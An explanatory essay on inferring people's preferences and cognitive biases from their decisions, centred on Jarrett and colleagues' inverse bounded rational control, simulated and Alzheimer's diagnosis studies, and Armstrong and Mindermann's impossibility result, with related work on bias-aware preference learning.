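Adaptivity is 1/η. An agent with low adaptivity incurs a large penalty for changing its beliefs, so it avoids actions that would change them. If the belief that follows a test is twice as likely after the test as under the default, the test incurs an extra penalty of η log 2, or about 0.69η. At η = 1.4, this is almost one unit of reward. The doctor still reads the result correctly but has less reason to order the test.

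A fully rational agent has unlimited flexibility and adaptivity but zero optimism. Van der Schaar compares limited flexibility with inconsistent behavior, nonzero optimism with overreaction and underreaction to evidence, and limited adaptivity with confirmation bias and neglect of base rates, all of which are familiar findings in psychology.

### Estimating the parameters

The investigator sees the test results and the doctor's actions, but not the doctor's beliefs. For any values of α, β and η, the recursion yields a policy and a distorted model of the world. A computer can use these to calculate how probable the doctor's actions were, given the results available at each step, by summing over all the beliefs the doctor might have held. The best estimates of α, β and η are the values that make the recorded actions most probable.

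Jarrett and colleagues explore the possible values by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through them at random but spends more time on values that make the data more probable. This gives a spread of plausible values instead of a single figure. It takes considerable computing time because it has to solve the recursion again for every set of values it tries.

### The simulated diagnosis test

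Jarrett and colleagues' main evaluation of the method uses the diagnosis task that supplied the figures for Doctors A and B, with a diagnostic test that is right 70 percent of the time. The reward is −1 for each test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for a wrong one, and the discount factor is 0.95. They generated 1,000 trajectories, each recording one patient's test results and the doctor's actions.

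The two flawed agents described earlier, which both tended to diagnose too early, come from this test. In the model's terms, one was over-optimistic and the other had low adaptivity. A simplified calculation shows why both stopped early. Suppose positive results outnumber negative ones by two. The table gives the total reward that each of four doctors, none of whom makes random errors, would expect from diagnosing illness at once and from testing again.

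| Doctor | Diagnose now | Test again |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Over-optimistic: believes the test is 80 percent accurate | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Low adaptivity: a test feels as if it costs 2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Unbiased, but a wrong diagnosis costs only 27 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Only the unbiased doctor with the true reward function waits for more evidence. The last row shows the kind of explanation that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is limited to, because it can change only R. In the actual simulation, the method's estimates for both agents were close to this figure of 27.

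With R fixed at its true value, inverse bounded rational control could distinguish the agents because their behavior was similar but not identical. In the simplified calculation, both biased doctors should keep testing when positive results lead by only one. The over-optimistic doctor expects to lose 4.0 by diagnosing at that point, while the doctor with low adaptivity expects to lose only 1.8. If both make random errors with α = 1, and these values stay roughly the same, the first will diagnose too soon about 2 percent of the time and the second about 14 percent. A thousand trajectories are enough to detect that difference.

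The new method had an advantage in the comparison because it received the true reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning had to estimate R and could not represent a bias. Jarrett and colleagues also generated the agents with the same family of planners that they fitted to the data, so the correct explanation had to be among the candidates. Hüyük has published code that reproduces the simulation and its results. Rerunning it would confirm that the method can recover these parameters when its model of the agent is right, but real doctors may have biases that the model leaves out.

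Kang and colleagues began with a similar check, recovering parameters they had set in simulated shopping trips. They then compared their estimates for real participants with clinical diagnoses, which they had not used in the fitting. In pairs of one participant with a cognitive impairment and one without, the estimate of how reliably each chose the better move ranked the two correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result is modest, but unlike the simulation check, it does not rely on data generated by the model itself.

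## Does inverse decision modeling overcome the impossibility result?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved their result for an observer who considers every planner and every reward function. Jarrett and colleagues consider one family of planners and, in their demonstrations, a single reward function R, so the two papers don't contradict each other. The framework also permits an investigator to infer R along with the biases, but it is harder to say whether restricting the planner would be enough by itself to make that inference work.

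### Inferring the reward and the biases together

The bounded agent puts weights α, β and η on its three information costs. Suppose we multiply R and all three weights by the same constant c, and leave the discount factor and the agent's defaults alone. If V becomes cV, every term in the equation for K is c times as large. When the agent has chosen its distorted model of the world, the equation for Q becomes

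Q(b, a) = β log Eₘ[ exp( K(b, a, m)/β ) ]

where the average uses the unbiased view σ₀. Inside the exponential c cancels, and the β in front makes Q c times as large. The equation for V has the same form, with α in place of β and Q in place of K. So cV solves the new equations, and Jarrett and colleagues proved that there is only one solution. The agent's actions depend on Q/α and its distorted model depends on K/β. Neither ratio has changed, so the agent behaves exactly as before.

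If c is positive, this only changes the units. In the simulated diagnosis task, a doctor's choice probabilities stay the same if we double the cost of a test from 1 to 2, the reward for a right diagnosis from 10 to 20, the penalty for a wrong one from 36 to 72, and the doctor's information costs.

A negative c is more troubling. With c = −1, the doctor gains 1 from each test, loses 10 for a right diagnosis and gains 36 for a wrong one. But α is also negative, so the worse an action is for the doctor, the more likely the doctor is to choose it. This doctor wants to misdiagnose patients, consistently acts against that wish, and treats them exactly as the first doctor does. Jarrett and colleagues' formulas allow negative weights, so Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-flipped pair exists even in this fairly realistic model of a person.

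Fixing R removes the problem because only c = 1 leaves R unchanged. Jarrett and colleagues also search over the logarithms of the weights, which keeps the weights positive and excludes any agent that works against R.

There is a larger ambiguity when the agent can see the state of the world directly. Suppose its beliefs are neutral and its only information cost is the cost of departing from its default policy π₀. Take any policy π that gives some probability to every action the default allows, and let

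R(s, a) = α log( π(a | s) / π₀(a) )

Now guess that V is zero in every state. Then Q equals R, and the equation for V gives

V(s) = α log Σₐ π₀(a) exp( R(s, a)/α ) = α log Σₐ π(a | s) = α log 1 = 0

so the guess was right. The agent's policy is π₀(a) exp(R(s, a)/α), which is π. For example, suppose a doctor whose default is an even split between testing and stopping orders a test 90 percent of the time. With α = 1, rewards of 0.59 for testing and −1.61 for stopping explain this perfectly. With α = 10, rewards of 5.9 and −16.1 do so equally well.

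This works for every positive α and for any policy of this kind, including one that results from a severe bias. Rawat and Rust give a similar example from econometrics, where a reward equal to the logarithm of the policy always fits perfectly but generally differs from the true reward. Restricting the planner to a sensible family is therefore not enough to identify the reward in this case, because R can account for any behavior the planner doesn't explain.

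When states are hidden, R is less able to fit arbitrary behavior. In the diagnosis task, R consists of six numbers, one for each of three actions in each of two states. Jarrett and colleagues' program calculates the doctor's choices at about 100 levels of belief, with two independent probabilities at each, so R's six numbers have to account for about 200 probabilities. The expected immediate reward of an action must also change linearly with the doctor's belief that the patient is ill. A bias that affects behavior in some other way may be impossible to reproduce by changing R.

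*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* credits Laidlaw and Russell (2021) with showing that observing uncertain people can improve reward inference, which gives this idea some support. So an investigator could plausibly recover R and the biases together from a task like diagnosis, up to a change of units and with the signs of the weights fixed. But nobody has proved this for the bounded agent, and Jarrett and colleagues list identifiability among the questions for future work.

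It also requires R to depend only on the hidden state and the action. If the reward can depend on the agent's belief, or on the whole history of observations as in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, it can again fit almost any behavior.

Jarrett and colleagues suggest Bayesian inference as one way to handle ambiguity. This helps when competing explanations predict somewhat different behavior, but if they predict the same behavior, the investigator's prior alone determines which is judged more probable.

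### What the Alzheimer's study found

Jarrett and colleagues also applied their method to patient records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. At each visit, six months apart, patients took a cognitive test and some had an MRI scan to measure the volume of the hippocampus. In the model, the clinician chooses whether to order a scan, and the patient's condition (normal, mildly impaired or demented) is the hidden state. The researchers removed visits without a cognitive test and cut off each record at the first skipped visit, which left 1,626 of 1,737 patients, with a median of three consecutive visits each.

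The researchers chose the reward function, R, themselves. It subtracts 1 for each scan and adds 2.5 when the clinician becomes more than 90 percent certain of the patient's condition, whether or not that belief is correct. They then estimated β, the weight on the penalty for optimism, so a larger β means less optimism. The last column below applies each estimate to the earlier example, in which a doctor has equal reason to believe two models of a test and one makes the test worth 2 units more. A neutral doctor would give the more favorable model a probability of 50 percent.

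| Patients | Estimated β | Probability given to the more favorable model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 63% |
| Carriers of ApoE4, a genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 50.08% |
| Women | 920.70 | 50.05% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 50.02% |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that clinicians were less optimistic about all three groups, and "even more so" about patients over 75. They note that this fits medical knowledge about who is at risk. But all three estimates describe practically neutral clinicians, and the differences among them would hardly affect a decision. The paper gives no margins of error for these estimates. The search also can't detect pessimism because it allows only positive weights, so a pessimistic clinician would probably appear as a neutral one with a very large β.

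More seriously, the paper reports results for only one reward function. Clinicians may have thought a scan was more worthwhile for some patients than for others, perhaps because an early diagnosis would change their care. A model with the same R for every patient would have to represent that preference as a difference in optimism, flexibility or adaptivity. The interpretation also depends on clinicians having decided when to scan, because the estimates would describe the research protocol if one had set the schedule.

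Could the data show that the biased-clinician explanation is better than a rational one with different preferences? Jarrett and colleagues compared how well several methods predicted clinicians' actions in records not used for fitting. Their measures included calibration error, which is the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies (lower is better), and a precision-recall score, which measures how well the predictions pick out the actions taken (higher is better).

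| Method | What it infers | Calibration error | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse bounded rational control | Biases, with R fixed | 0.16 ± 0.00 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | R, assuming rationality | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.09 |
| Interpole | Beliefs and when the clinician acts on them | 0.17 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.09 |
| Imitation by a neural network | Neither preferences nor biases | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.08 |

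The rational model identified the clinicians' actions about as well as the biased one. Its probabilities were less accurate, which is some evidence against that particular model. But the neural network was almost as well calibrated as the bounded agent, even though it did not model what clinicians wanted or believed, so good calibration is weak evidence that the estimated biases are real. A rational model with a better estimate of random error might also match the bounded agent's calibration.

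Jarrett and colleagues present the comparison more modestly, as a "sanity check" that their interpretable model doesn't predict much worse than the alternatives. A model that failed this check would describe the clinicians poorly. Theirs passes, but that can't establish that R was right.

### Specifications or assumptions?

Jarrett and colleagues call the fixed parameters "active specifications" that the investigator chooses, and deny that they are assumptions about the agent. They say only that the agent behaves as if the model were true. On this view, fixing R sets a standard without making any claim about what clinicians want, and the estimated parameters measure how behavior departs from that standard.

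This is a good defense when the method is used for an audit. An examiner can mark an essay against a set of criteria without believing that the student was trying to satisfy them. A hospital can also decide that a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times as bad as a right one is good, and check which of its doctors act accordingly. Doctors who disagree with that ratio are still accountable for their decisions.

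The defense is weaker once the hospital wants to correct what it finds. The as-if description is adequate for measuring a departure from the hospital's standard, but choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause. As the earlier calculation showed, an unbiased doctor who sets the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 27 instead of 36 stops testing too soon by the hospital's standard. With R fixed at the hospital's figures, the method can only attribute this to some combination of inflexibility, optimism and low adaptivity. If the hospital then sends the doctor on a course about the accuracy of tests, the doctor will learn nothing new and will keep stopping early.

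The standard of unbiased knowledge raises a similar problem. In the Alzheimer's study, the researchers centered σ₀, the neutral view of the world, on a model they had estimated from the patient records. A clinician who used relevant information missing from the records could look biased.

Someone who wants to learn unknown values can't use the defense. If the investigator fixes R, the method assumes what it was supposed to find. If the investigator fixes the biases and infers R, any error in the biases will carry over into R. That may be harmless in a description, but R must be what the person actually wants if a machine will act on it. Whatever the investigator calls them, the fixed biases are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense when they are used for this purpose.

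Jarrett and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a model's usefulness "depends entirely" on how the investigator designs and specifies it, and that the investigator can't choose R arbitrarily. As a safeguard, they check that the fitted model still predicts behavior well, but that check can't distinguish Doctor A from Doctor B.

### Other sources of the missing assumption

Changing the environment can separate explanations that predict the same behavior in the original one, if we know how the bias carries over. Suppose Doctors A and B switch to a test that is right 66 percent of the time. Doctor A knows the test's accuracy and needs to be 80 percent sure to make a diagnosis. After two more positive results than negative ones, A is 79 percent sure and tests again. Doctor B needs to be 90 percent sure and overrated the old test by ten percentage points. If B also overrates the new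 test by ten points, B thinks it is 76 percent accurate, is 91 percent sure after the same results, and makes a diagnosis.

The doctors now behave differently only because we assumed that B's error would stay at ten points. If B overrated the new test by eight points, B would be 89 percent sure and would test again, just like A. An observer can therefore use the new test to detect B's bias only if they already know how that bias works.

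*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tried in 2019 to learn such regularities from behavior across many tasks. This requires less from the investigator than specifying every bias by hand, but it assumes that one planner applies to all the tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann say work of this kind also needs either an assumption that people are close to Boltzmann-rational or examples that teach the planner directly. Jarrett and colleagues object that the resulting planner, a neural network, can't be interpreted.

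Sometimes the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about how the direction of their serve affected their chance of winning. The researchers set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form the beliefs could take. Inverse decision modeling also fixes R, but the rules of tennis and the players' profession provide a much stronger reason for the choice of R than there is for assigning a clinician a reward of 2.5 for certainty.

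Economists who want to infer the reward often fix just one value in each state. Researchers studying readers of serialized fiction, for instance, set the reward for giving up the series at zero. If a state offers k actions, this leaves k − 1 unknown rewards, matching the number of independent values the policy supplies. The calculation then has a unique answer, but only if the discount factor and the agent's beliefs are also known. Economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, but Doctor B violates this assumption. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong value for the fixed reward can also lead to wrong predictions about new circumstances, even when the model fits existing behavior perfectly.

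*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers two assumptions about how people improve. The first is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose mistakes become negligible in time. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by copying its most recent action in each state, but the paper proves that, for some such learners, any estimate of the full reward function will have errors that don't fade with time. The second assumption, a Boltzmann learner, allows a better estimate because the learner's own valuations must converge to the true ones. Both assumptions exclude someone like Doctor B who never discovers how accurate the test is, so they help with inexperience but not with a permanent bias.

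An observer might instead assume only a limit on how badly people do, without a theory of how they err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a declared bound on how far they fall short of the best possible total reward. The method keeps every reward function that respects all the bounds, so each additional person can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A tight enough bound also excludes the sign-flipped reward function, because a doctor who usually heals patients would fall far short of the best possible total if harming them were rewarded. But someone has to supply the bounds, and one that is too strict may exclude the true reward function. A reward that is the same everywhere always remains in the set, because nobody can fall short of the best total under it, so the method needs additional criteria to choose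 among the remaining reward functions.

Another approach is to ask a judge which choices are mistaken. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* when training language models on simulated human preferences. They turned multiple-choice questions designed to trigger cognitive biases into pairs of answers, one biased and one not, and marked the biased answer as preferred in a set share of cases. A separate language model estimated the probability that each preference reflected a bias, and the training gave suspect preferences less weight by lowering their Boltzmann rationality parameter. Even when three of every four preferences favored the biased answer, the adjustment made the trained model more likely to choose the unbiased one.

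The judge supplies a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. This assumption is easiest to defend when there is an independent standard of correctness. Horter and colleagues used questions that can be answered with probability theory, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Probability theory can't determine whether someone who works every weekend is ambitious or has misjudged what will make them happy.

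Finally, an observer can intervene. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results. A user with a static bias misreads results at fixed rates. Suppose the user counts 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures as successes. An option that works half the time will seem to work 60 percent of the time. This user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the option worked 60 percent of the time, so the observer cannot tell the two apart, however many choices they see.

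This ambiguity differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's because it is between a bias and a fact about the environment. In the simulations, an observer that also saw the results could learn which kind of user it was watching. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the environment and still can't determine R.

Biechy and colleagues then considered confirmation bias, in which the user overlooks failures of an option that already seems good. They proved that forcing the option to fail repeatedly can reveal this bias if it is strong enough, because an unbiased user gives up on the option while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulation, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types almost completely, but the simulated bias was extreme: at the start of the test, the biased user would notice only about 3 failures in 10,000. Weaker biases are harder to detect, and nobody has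 tried the method on people. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that nobody should fabricate results.

Forced failures can also fail to reveal a static bias. If the user sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, a forced failure looks the same to them as to an unbiased user. Whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias remains open.

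The test's success also depends on having only two explanations to choose between. Someone who keeps choosing an option after 16 failures may be overlooking the failures, or may like the option whether or not it succeeds.
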